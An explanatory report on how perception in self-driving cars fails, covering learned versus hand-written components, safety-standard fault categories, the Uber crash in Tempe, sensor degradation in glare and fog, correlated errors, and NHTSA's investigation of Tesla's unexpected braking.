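# Perception failures in self-driving vehicles and the regulation of learned components through safety standards

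## How a self-driving car works and which of its parts are learned

In a self-driving car, software steers, accelerates and brakes. Sensors record the surroundings many times a second. An onboard computer uses the recordings to estimate what is on the road and how it is moving, then computes a path for the car. Passengers already ride without a driver in several American cities. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, had covered more than 200 million driverless miles by August 2026, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for such vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

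Much of a self-driving car's software consists of learned components, parts whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Learned components handle most of perception, the step that turns sensor data into an estimate of what is around the vehicle, and a growing share of motion planning, the step that chooses the vehicle's path and speed. They can misjudge a scene even when the code has no bugs and no part of the car is broken. Established safety engineering methods were developed around more conventional systems, and Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, argue that these methods are poorly suited to machine learning and to the sensing that feeds it.

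### One scene, from sensor to brake

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 km/h. The car covers about 11 metres a second and needs about 9 metres to stop under hard braking on a dry road. That leaves roughly 6 metres, or a little over half a second, for everything that has to happen before the brakes engage. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, gives a nearly identical example in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* to explain why the company cares so much about speed and accuracy.

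*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes classical self-driving software as a chain of modules for perception, prediction, planning and control, each passing its output to the next.

The chain starts after sensing, which is mostly hardware and hand-written signal-processing code. Cameras pick up colour and texture, so they can register signs and traffic lights. Lidar measures distance by bouncing laser pulses off surfaces. Radar measures speed and works in rain or fog too thick for a camera. Waymo uses all three and argues in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that no single sensor can replace the combination. Tesla relies on cameras alone. The van blocks the line of sight of any of these sensors, so there is little to process until the pedestrian's shoulder and leading leg clear the van's edge.

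Detection is the first step in perception, and it relies on learned components. A neural network takes the camera image, often together with lidar points, and outputs a list of objects, each with a position, a class such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist", and a confidence score. People vary so much in shape, clothing and posture, and are so often partly hidden, that nobody has managed to write adequate rules for finding them in pixels.

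Tracking then links the detections from one frame to the next and calculates each object's speed from its change in position. If the pedestrian moves 15 centimetres towards the car's lane in a tenth of a second, the tracker estimates their speed at 1.5 metres a second. Engineers have traditionally written the tracker by hand, as a filter that predicts each object's next position and corrects the estimate with each new measurement. Many trackers report a new object only after it has appeared in several consecutive frames, which removes brief false detections but delays the response to real objects. Newer networks do some of the tracking by processing several frames of sensor data at once.

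The next module forecasts where each road user will be over the coming seconds, because the car needs to respond differently to a stopped pedestrian than to a walking one. Early systems extended each road user's current motion in a straight line. Developers now usually train a network on recordings of what road users went on to do. The forecast depends on the class that detection assigned, since a bicycle can move but a lamp post can't. Molloy and McDermid point out that a wrong class can produce a wrong forecast, and that this was one factor in the federal investigation of the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona.

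Planning turns all this into a trajectory, meaning a path with a speed at every point. In this scene the car could brake in its lane or swerve around the pedestrian into the oncoming lane. A hand-written planner generates many such candidates, gives each a penalty for collision risk, discomfort and broken traffic rules, and picks the one with the lowest total. Some developers now use training in this step too. *AI Alignment*, by the self-driving truck developer Aurora, describes a design in which one part of the software proposes a broad set of behaviours and another ranks them.

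Control has changed less than the other parts. It converts the planned trajectory into commands for steering, throttle and brakes, and corrects them as the car drifts off course. Engineers understand the physics well enough to write down the equations.

Every later step depends on the output of perception, which Molloy and McDermid call the "world model". They stress that the decision-making software has to treat this model as true because it has no other source to check the model against. Even a flawless planner can therefore drive straight at a pedestrian who is missing from the world model.

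### Training, confidence and thresholds

A network for detection starts as a very large formula with millions of adjustable numbers, its weights. The training material is a collection of labelled examples: images in which people have drawn a box around every pedestrian, car and traffic cone. For each image the network computes an output, and a second formula, the loss, measures how far the output lies from the label. A common choice for an object that really is a pedestrian is

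L = −ln(p),

where p is the score between 0 and 1 that the network gave to "pedestrian". A score of 0.2 yields a loss of 1.6, and a score of 0.9 a loss of only 0.1. The training program then works out, for every weight w, in which direction a small change would lower the loss, and makes that change:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

with η a small step size. After a great many repetitions the scores fit the labels well, and engineers test the network on images it has not met. At no point does anyone write down what a pedestrian is. Molloy and McDermid single this out as a difficulty for classical safety engineering, since developers never explicitly specify the function that they end up relying on.

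Planners can learn the same way, with the recorded actions of good drivers as the labels. Another method is reinforcement learning, in which the software drives in a simulator and the training program rewards or penalises it for what happens. Waymo uses this method to train its driving software, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025).

A trained detector outputs a score, and a threshold determines whether the car treats the detection as an object it will brake for. Engineers usually pick this threshold. Suppose the car processes ten frames a second, and the scores for the emerging pedestrian run 0.35, 0.60, 0.93 and then stay high. With a threshold of 0.5, the pedestrian enters the object list in the second frame, and with 0.9, in the third. If the tracker also requires three detections in a row, it confirms the pedestrian 0.3 seconds after the first frame with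 the lower threshold and 0.4 seconds after it with the higher one. Of the just over half a second available, the higher threshold leaves about 0.15 seconds for prediction, planning and the brakes.

Lowering the threshold causes more shadows and roadside posters to be classified as pedestrians, and a car that brakes hard for nothing is more likely to be hit from behind. Engineers call the phantom object a false positive and the missed pedestrian a false negative. For a given network, moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. Only a better network or better sensor data can reduce both.

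A network that gives a confidence score of 0.93 may be right less often than 93 times in 100. Molloy and McDermid warn that such measures often lack statistical robustness and that networks tend to be overconfident on inputs that were rare in the training data.

### Modular and end-to-end designs

In the chain described so far, engineers decide what information passes between the modules. An early system might have recorded a vehicle's type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. This arrangement makes debugging easier, because after a near miss someone can check whether the pedestrian was in the object list. It also loses information, since a box with a velocity does not show that the pedestrian is looking at a phone. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that the modules can also be optimized for different goals, because engineers may tune perception to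 score well on detection benchmarks that are only weakly connected to good driving.

An end-to-end system replaces the chain of separate modules with one network that maps sensor data to motion. Training uses the error in the final driving output to adjust every weight, including those in the layers that process raw pixels. Tesla uses this approach, which its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, explained in an October 2025 post covered in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. He gave the example of a car deciding whether to go around a puddle by briefly entering an empty oncoming lane. Such judgements are hard to code, and Elluswamy argues that they are easier to learn from human driving. Tesla's fleet supplies the equivalent of 500 years of human driving a day. Wayve, a British developer, takes a similar approach. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning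 Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, its chief executive, Alex Kendall, accepts "sensor inputs, motion output, gigantic neural net in the middle" as a simple description of the product. Axios groups Waabi with these companies.

Waymo has replaced its many small specialised models with a few large ones, which it trains together end to end. One part combines the sensor data and outputs objects, a second interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle, and a third predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory. Waymo kept readable outputs between the parts and added a separate onboard layer that checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. It calls that layer AI-based, so the check is also partly learned. Waymo also tried something closer to a single network, a research model called EMMA. According to Understanding AI, EMMA handled complex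 scenes well but was weak at spatial reasoning and took a lot of computing power to run.

Other companies openly mix the approaches. NVIDIA sells a design that pairs an end-to-end network with a safety-certified perception and planning stack. *AV 3.0*, from the self-driving truck developer Torc, describes perception, prediction and planning modules that are trained together inside rule-based guardrails. Aurora combines learned driving with fixed rules of the road and doubts that any system sold as "end-to-end" is purely end-to-end in practice, or will stay that way.

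Aurora is probably right, though like every company quoted here, it has a product to sell. Waymo's warnings about rivals' designs favour Waymo itself, which has a long head start, as Axios notes. Wayve and Tesla have benefited with investors from telling a simple story about one big network. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo more usefully explains in Understanding AI that "end-to-end" describes a way of training that can also be used for a system with distinct modules. For crash investigators, the label matters less than whether the software produced an intermediate output, such as an object list, that a person can compare with the video.

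### Who is driving, and where

A missed pedestrian has different consequences depending on whether a human is supposed to be watching. ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) defines the usual scale, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). Up to Level 2, the human remains the driver. A Level 2 feature, which this report calls driver assistance, controls both steering and speed while the human supervises at all times. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems (ADS), which perform the entire driving task while engaged. At Level 3, a person must still be ready to take over on request, while a Level 4 system can bring the car to a safe stop by itself.

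A car's level of automation depends on its design and on the feature in use, so one car can operate at several levels in a single trip. A person using driver assistance is still the driver, even if they stop watching the road.

Tesla's main product, Full Self-Driving, is a driver-assistance system despite its name. Tesla's product page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, states that the feature requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) classes it as a "partial automation system" in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla about crashes in poor visibility. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Tesla now sells it in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving, after Germany objected that the old name misled buyers. Waymo's robotaxis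 are Level 4, so nobody in the car is responsible for braking if the software misses a pedestrian.

Tesla also runs a small robotaxi service in six US metropolitan areas, with safety drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*. Tesla now promises unsupervised driving in customers' own cars in the second quarter of 2027, at first only where its robotaxis already operate.

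Those zones are an example of an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is meant to drive. Tesla's robotaxis keep to low-speed routes and largely stay off highways. Tesla can offer its supervised product almost anywhere, at up to 85 miles an hour, because a human is responsible for the driving. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines the domain in similar terms, and an amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), contains the narrow example of automated valet parking, in parking areas, at no more than 30 km/h. Something in the car has to enforce these limits. If the domain excludes dense fog, for example, the perception software also has to recognise dense fog.

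### Standards, regulations and approval

A technical standard, such as the one that defines the SAE levels, sets out definitions, methods or requirements that experts have agreed on. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A regulation is law, and the manufacturers it covers must comply. Regulators often use standards in their own work. NHTSA, for example, used SAE's definition of the driving task in its letter to Tesla.

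Countries also differ on when the state checks a vehicle. Under type approval, the European system, an authority must approve the design before the manufacturer can sell the vehicle. Under self-certification, the American system, the manufacturer declares that the vehicle complies, and the regulator acts afterwards through investigations and recalls. The UN forum had to serve both, so its negotiators drafted two parallel texts on automated driving, one for each of the international agreements under which countries cooperate on vehicle rules. According to the record of the talks in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the carmakers' association welcomed the texts as a bridge between the two systems.

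## What it means for a learned component to fail

A car can miss a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van for different reasons. A laser may have burned out, or a programmer may have made a mistake. The software may not have been designed to handle a person appearing there, or the detection network may not be good enough. A bystander can't tell these failures apart, but engineers have to, because replacing a laser won't improve a weak network.

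### Four ways to miss a pedestrian

ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for functional safety, distinguishes between a fault, an error and a failure. As *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) summarises them, a fault is an abnormal condition, an error is a wrong value that results from it, and a failure is the loss of the intended behaviour. A cracked lens, a blurred image and a car that doesn't brake would be one such sequence. Other fields use the words differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows a software standard in which the error comes first and the fault is its result.

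A random hardware failure occurs when a physical part breaks or wears out unpredictably. For example, the laser diode in a lidar may lose power, so that too little light comes back from a pedestrian. A second lidar gives some protection. Engineers can still estimate how often such parts fail, and they measure the rate in failures per billion hours (Schildbach, 2018, *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*).

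A systematic fault is a mistake in design or manufacture that causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. Suppose a bug timestamps each camera image a fifth of a second late. At 40 km/h the car moves 2.2 metres in that time, so the camera and lidar place a pedestrian in different positions, and the software may discard the detection. Every car with that software has the bug, and so does any backup computer running the same code. Schildbach cites experiments in which even independent teams tended to make the same errors.

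A car can also miss the pedestrian when every part is intact and all its code runs as intended. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that ISO 26262 implicitly treats a system as safe if it perfectly implements its design. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers functional insufficiencies, which are shortfalls in the specification or performance of a component that works as designed.

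An insufficiency of specification means that the requirements themselves are wrong or incomplete. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) gives the example of a detection range too short for the roads on which the car drives. A car travelling at 80 km/h needs about 36 metres to stop. If engineers allow that speed but require the car to detect pedestrians at only 30 metres, a detector that meets the requirement still reports the pedestrian too late.

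In a performance insufficiency, the requirement is adequate but the technology does not meet it. A detector may find nearly every pedestrian but miss one in a shiny rain cape under a low sun. The cape and the sun are the triggering condition, the circumstances in which the weakness causes dangerous behaviour.

A learned component can fail in all four ways. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) separates weaknesses of the trained model from faults in the hardware and software that run it, and leaves those faults to conventional functional safety. Causes also combine, so a lidar with a worn laser may work in clear air but fail in fog.

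A single wrong output is often harmless. Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that a car can make up for one missed frame by braking harder a moment later, but a long run of misses leads to a collision. They add that prediction and planning have no "ground truth", meaning no correct answer to compare the output with. A forecast that a car will go straight is wrong if it ruled out a plausible turn, but not necessarily wrong just because the car then turns.

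### Do learned components fail differently?

In the 2023 IEEE Spectrum article *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Missy Cummings, an engineer and former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, argues that AI in cars has its own ways of failing. She compares a driving network to a language model, since both make statistical guesses based on training data. She considers the failures extremely hard to predict because developers can't model every possibility. The same car can behave very differently on the same stretch of road at different times of day, possibly because of the angle of the sun. She also cites phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it from owners of two Tesla models. Cummings wants regulators to set operating boundaries for such systems and not leave companies to police themselves.

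Her examples don't establish that learning is to blame. She calls the cause of phantom braking a mystery, and a badly chosen threshold or a hand-written radar rule could produce it as easily as a neural network could. She also attributes several crashes to human coding errors, which can occur in any software. The claim that learned components are different needs more careful support, and engineers have offered several arguments for it.

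One concerns the missing specification. Nobody writes down what a pedestrian is, and Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, argue that training examples are no substitute. A specification covers an unlimited number of cases, while a training set contains a finite number that may not be representative. Burton shows how much a requirement such as "detect a pedestrian in the road" leaves open: what counts as a pedestrian, from what distance, how much of the body has to be visible, and how many frames in a row the network may get wrong. He writes the ideal as

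for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)).

Here A(i) means that the input fits the assumptions about where and how the car drives, M(i) is the output of the learned system, and G is the guarantee that this output has to meet. Nobody can prove this for every possible image, so developers measure a failure rate on a sample:

λ = (number of inputs that meet A but violate G) / (number of inputs that meet A).

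A system passes if 1 − λ exceeds a target. The result depends on how closely the sample matches the frequency of each situation on real roads, and nobody knows those frequencies exactly.

Hand-written software has much the same problem. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, object that any automated car will meet situations its developers didn't foresee, whatever kind of software it runs. A hand-written pedestrian detector would need the same missing definition. Salay and Czarnecki explain that developers turned to machine learning because writing a specification was difficult. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) reports that its statistical methods largely work for both kinds of component, though learned components need extra care to avoid overfitting, in which a network learns incidental details of its training data.

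This objection seems right to me as far as the task goes, but learning does add a dependence on data.

 If the training images contain few wheelchair users, the detector may be weak on wheelchair users without anyone having decided that it should be.

A clearer difference is that errors are harder to locate in a network. An engineer can often trace a wrong output of hand-written code to particular lines. A network's output depends on all its weights together, and Nolte and colleagues count this black-box character among the problems specific to AI. Hand-written driving software can be hard to diagnose too. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) cites a study of 221 bugs in seven robotics systems, where failures often spanned several components even when the fix was in a single file. But a network has no equivalent file in which reviewers could find a faulty instruction.

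Networks can also react strongly to small changes in their input. Nolte and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinearity that lets a network learn almost any pattern. Hand-written rules can change their output just as abruptly. For example, a planner that brakes hard for obstacles nearer than 20 metres will do so at a reading of 19.9 but not at 20.1. An engineer can find that threshold in the code, though, and test both sides of it. A camera image has millions of pixel values, and nobody can look up where a network's classification changes from "pedestrian" to "bicycle".

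For the same reason, success in one case is weak evidence of success in a similar one. Testers of ordinary software can group inputs that follow the same path through the code and try a few from each group, but a network may produce different outputs for two scenes that look alike to a person. Burton adds that failures aren't spread evenly over the possible inputs, so good average performance can hide a cluster of them. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) concludes that developers must assume a learned component will fail periodically.

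Hand-written programs also fail on cases that nobody tested. Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge that these programs have an "error rate" too, and Schildbach writes that testing after the fact can't assure the quality of any software. Learned components differ from hand-written programs in degree in this respect, but the difference is large for anyone deciding how much to rely on a passed test.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

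On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental automated driving system (ADS). An operator sat behind the wheel to intervene in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data.

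| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
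| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian from about 350 feet away, but the software never classified her as one. Each time the classification changed, it treated her as a new object and ignored its record of where she had been. Without that history, it predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough for a new history to form, the software predicted that anything it had classified as a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. Before the last 1.2 seconds, it never predicted that she would end up fully in the car's path.

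Even a correct classification might not have been enough. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, and could predict a crossing only if it continuously classified the person as a pedestrian. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times by then, and its operators had occasionally encountered people crossing roads between crosswalks.

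When the software finally detected an emergency, a rule held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay to stop false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. The car covered about 19 metres in that second. The design also allowed full braking only if it could prevent a collision, and by then it could not, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator grabbed the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck the woman at 39 mph.

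The ADS reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so nothing points to a random hardware failure. The braking delay and the lack of any provision for jaywalkers were insufficiencies of specification. The delay wasn't a fault in the strict sense because it worked as Uber had designed it. The unstable classification was a performance insufficiency that probably came from a learned component, though the NTSB mentions machine learning only in general terms and doesn't identify the modules that used it. The rules on tracking history and braking, by contrast, look like explicit design decisions.

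The crash gives mixed support to the idea that learned components fail differently. Investigators could explain what each braking rule did, and Uber could then change it. They recorded that the classifier's output kept changing but did not explain in detail why. Yet some of the most serious gaps were in the parts of the software that engineers had written by hand. If the software had kept the tracking history, it would have had a record of the object moving towards the car's lane, even when it classified the object wrongly.

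Uber later replayed the sensor data through software from September 2018. Uber told the NTSB that the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This version kept the tracking history, allowed for jaywalkers and no longer delayed braking, but it also contained other changes. The replay therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from better rules.

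### What public records leave out

Few crashes of automated cars have as detailed a public record as Uber's, yet readers still have to infer which parts of its software were learned. Less is known about other cases, such as the Cruise robotaxi that ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco in March 2023. Cummings reports that Cruise blamed a faulty model, which had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected correct lidar data. Koopman and Widen describe a tracking system that followed the front half of the bus and ignored the back half, which the car had detected. Engineers use the word "model" for both trained networks and hand-written trackers that assume vehicles are rigid, and either could behave this way.

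Recall reports to NHTSA have a field for the cause of a defect, and Waymo left it empty twice in 2026. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo disclosed that its cars might detect a flooded lane on a faster road and slow down without stopping. This suggests a problem after detection, but the report doesn't specify whether a trained planner or a written rule let the car continue. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers cars that drove into freeway construction zones. Waymo attributed this to wrongly prioritising avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone", so either planning or perception could have failed. Even knowing which one failed wouldn't show whether the faulty code was learned, because developers use training in both.

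Wider counts have the same gap. Cummings linked automotive AI to at least 25 confirmed deaths in the United States between 2016 and 2023. Her figure includes driver-assistance systems, and she doesn't separate deaths that involved a learned component's error from those that involved a written rule or an inattentive driver.

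## How learned perception fails

The Uber investigation did not explain why the software kept changing its classification of the woman. Engineers know more about how learned perception generally fails.

### Rare objects and unfamiliar places

Training lowers the average loss over all examples, so learning to recognise an object that hardly ever appears lowers that average very little. Suppose one labelled object in 5,000 is an overturned lorry and the rest are ordinary vehicles. The network gives ordinary vehicles a score of 0.9, for a loss of about 0.1, and overturned lorries a score of 0.1, for a loss of 2.3. The lorries then contribute about 0.0005 to an average loss of about 0.1, so recognising every one perfectly would lower the average by less than half a percent. Developers can collect more pictures of rare objects or give them extra weight in the loss, but only for objects they have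 thought of.

If all the network's scores for a lorry stay below the detection threshold, the lorry never enters the object list, and the car drives on as if the lane were empty. If the network mistakes a horse and cart for a parked van, the car may plan to pass it assuming it will stay still.

Distribution shift is a difference between a component's training data and the data it receives in use. Suppose a detector misses 0.5% of pedestrians in clear weather and 8% in snow. In a city with snow during 0.1% of driving time, it misses 0.51% overall. If the company expands to a city with snow during 10% of driving time, the same network misses 1.25% there. The developer could have predicted this increase from the two measured rates, but could not predict the miss rate for a type of tram that appears in none of the test data. Molloy and McDermid write that learned models often fail to generalise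 beyond the distribution of their training data. Developers can also cause a shift by changing a camera or its image-processing software, because the network then receives different images of the same road.

### Misplaced confidence

Wrong outputs would do less harm if they reliably came with low scores. Many networks compute their scores with a formula called softmax,

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

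where z_i is the network's raw number for class i. Only the differences between the raw numbers affect the result. Raw numbers of 4, 1 and 0 for "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "signpost" produce a score of 0.94 for "pedestrian". Raw numbers of −2, −5 and −6 produce exactly the same score, even though all three are low. The scores have to add up to 1, so an object that belongs to none of the classes can still get a high score for one of them. Most detectors have an extra "background" class for such cases, but if an unfamiliar obstacle ends up there, the car treats it as empty space.

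Engineers can use a sample of recorded data to rescale the scores so that detections with a score of 0.9 are right about 90% of the time, but the correction may stop working when conditions differ from those in the sample. Molloy and McDermid distinguish three sources of uncertainty: the imperfect fit of the model, poor input data, and use outside the intended scope. A score of 0.6 doesn't indicate which of these is responsible, so the planner may wait for a clearer frame when it should be slowing down.

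### Glare, fog and dirt

Each pixel of a camera sensor can record only so much light. When a low sun saturates part of the image, all the pixels there record the same maximum value, so the data contain no information about a pedestrian in front of the sun, and better training can't recover it. Software can also lose detail later, when it compresses the sensor's range of brightness into an ordinary image. Tesla said in April 2025 that its "direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Working from raw sensor counts could avoid the losses from compression, but it can't restore detail lost to saturation.

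Fog weakens the contrast between an object and its background with distance d, roughly as

C(d) = C₀ · exp(−βd).

In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, the extinction coefficient β is about 0.03 per metre, so a pedestrian 50 metres away keeps about 22% of their contrast. A network trained mostly on clear images may give this faint shape a low detection score until the car is much closer. Lidar light has to travel to the pedestrian and back, which leaves about 5% of the clear-air signal, and droplets near the car reflect some pulses and create false points. Radar works better in fog because its wavelength, a few millimetres, is much larger than the droplets.

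Dirt can block a camera altogether. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) describes minor property damage involving a Tesla feature that moves a car with nobody in it. The agency links these impacts to limits in how the system monitors its surroundings and to how it responds to blocked cameras and parking gates. According to Molloy and McDermid, total camera failures are now rare, but software has difficulty identifying some intermittent and analogue faults while the car is moving.

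A car needs a way to detect when its sensor data is unreliable. Developers can train another classifier for this, but it will also produce false alarms and misses. If it misses a degraded image, the car may continue at full speed without having detected every object around it.

### Correlated errors

Because a car processes many frames a second, occasional misses would matter little if they were independent. If a detector missed a pedestrian in 1% of frames, for example, and the car had ten frames in which to react, the chance of missing the pedestrian in all ten would be 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰.

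Now suppose that in one encounter in 10,000, glare blinds the camera for all ten frames. With g for the share of such encounters, p for the ordinary miss rate and n for the number of frames, the chance of a complete miss is

P = g + (1 − g) · pⁿ ≈ 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻²⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁴.

The result is 10¹⁶ times the first estimate. Adding frames doesn't help, because g is the same whether the camera takes ten pictures or a hundred during the glare.

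These errors are correlated, meaning one miss makes another more likely. They are hard to find with tests on single images because, in this example, glare raises the average miss rate per frame only from 1% to about 1.01%. A tester who examined whole encounters would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing even one complete miss. An unusual coat or an unfamiliar vehicle can have the same effect as glare, since it looks much the same from one frame to the next. Cars with the same software share the same weakness, so a fleet may fail repeatedly at one junction when the sun is low.

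### What a second type of sensor adds

The benefit of a second sensor depends mostly on how rarely something disables both. A second camera facing the same sun offers little protection from glare, while radar doesn't depend on visible light. Suppose glare makes the camera miss the pedestrian throughout one encounter in 10,000, and the radar misses the pedestrian throughout one in 1,000 for unrelated reasons. Both sensors then fail together in one encounter in ten million. But if wet snow covers both sensors in one encounter in 100,000, the combined failure rate is at least one in 100,000, about a hundred times higher.

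The software that combines the data can also be a shared weakness. Many research systems convert camera and lidar data into one map of the scene from above, and a network detects objects in that map. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) reports that such systems get substantially worse when data from either sensor is missing, corrupted or noisy. A network that always had both sensors during training can come to depend on both. The paper adds a module to handle the loss or corruption of one sensor, which improved results across a wide range of simulated sensor problems. *SARFusion* (2026) instead keeps separate camera, lidar and combined branches and chooses among them for each object according to their estimated reliability. Such estimates can also be wrong. In Cruise's account of its bus crash, the software rejected correct lidar data.

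Elon Musk has used the difficulty of combining sensors to defend Tesla's removal of radar in 2021. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* quotes private messages in which Musk argued that Tesla's cameras had become so good that radar added more noise than information. This is plausible for simple radar, which may not distinguish a stopped car from a bridge above the road. But Musk conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", and said that no such radar existed. Electrek replies that high-resolution radar is now widespread. Musk's objection therefore applies to simple radar and doesn't show that cameras alone are enough. Molloy and McDermid favour diverse sensors but acknowledge that they cost more and need more computing power.

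### Experiments with simulated bad weather

Researchers can measure some of these effects by corrupting clear recordings and running detectors on the result. The best-known benchmark of this kind for 3D object detection is *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong et al., 2023), which includes 27 corruptions of camera and lidar data, such as bad weather, sensor noise and motion blur. Dong and colleagues applied these to three public datasets, KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo (*Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, 2024). They corrupted only the validation data and left the training data clean, so the benchmark tests how detectors cope with distribution shift (*RoboFusion*, 2024). KITTI has 3,712 training samples and 3,769 validation samples, while nuScenes has 700 training scenes and 150 validation scenes, recorded with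 six cameras and a lidar.

The main measure is average precision. Precision is the share of detections that are real objects, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the threshold increases recall and usually reduces precision. For KITTI, researchers average the precision at 40 levels of recall:

AP = (1/40) · Σ p(k/40), for k = 1 to 40,

where p(r) is the best precision the detector reaches at recall r or higher, and zero if it never reaches r. If fog hides 30% of the cars at every threshold, AP can't exceed 70%, even without a single false detection.

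Dong and colleagues tested 24 detectors. Corruptions related to motion, such as errors in correcting lidar data for the car's own movement, significantly reduced the performance of every model. Detectors that used only cameras were extremely vulnerable to corrupted images, while those that combined cameras with lidar held up better. Other experiments had similar results. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) cites one in which fog, snow, low light and blur sharply reduced the performance of camera-based models, by amounts that varied between designs. In another, dirt, raindrops and fog on the camera side significantly reduced performance, and lidar and radar helped compensate.

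Simulated fog only approximates real fog, which also wets the lens and changes how people drive. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) therefore adds a test on real fog, from a dataset that researchers collected over more than 10,000 km of driving in northern Europe. Visibility in the dataset's fog samples ranged from 20 to 100 metres. The paper's method uses a generative model to clean up sensor data before detection. Such a model fills gaps with plausible content, so it may fill in empty road where there is a pedestrian.

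The 27 corruptions were still in use in September 2026, when *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) compared detectors on them. It also examines how networks trained on one kind of noise cope with others. This matters because a developer who knows the list can prepare a detector for those corruptions without making it more robust to anything else. Average precision also reveals little about correlated errors. Two detectors can have the same score even if one misses objects in scattered frames and the other misses a single pedestrian in every frame.

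### Needless braking

A false detection occurs when the perception system detects an object that isn't there. The edge of a shadow, for example, may resemble the edge of an obstacle closely enough to pass the detection threshold, and the planner then brakes unnecessarily.

NHTSA spent more than four years investigating unexpected braking in about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed. Many drivers reported sunshine and shadows on the road, with no vehicle ahead in their lane. Most pressed the accelerator to override the braking. After removing duplicates, the agency counted about 25,900 incidents in its own and Tesla's records, none of which was a collision.

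Some of Tesla's data showed a pattern that matched its change from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. This fits poorly with Musk's claim that radar did more harm than good, but it doesn't prove that the change caused the braking. Complaints also rose with news coverage and a recall. Tesla released two software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022. Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026, and Tesla did not bring back radar during that time.

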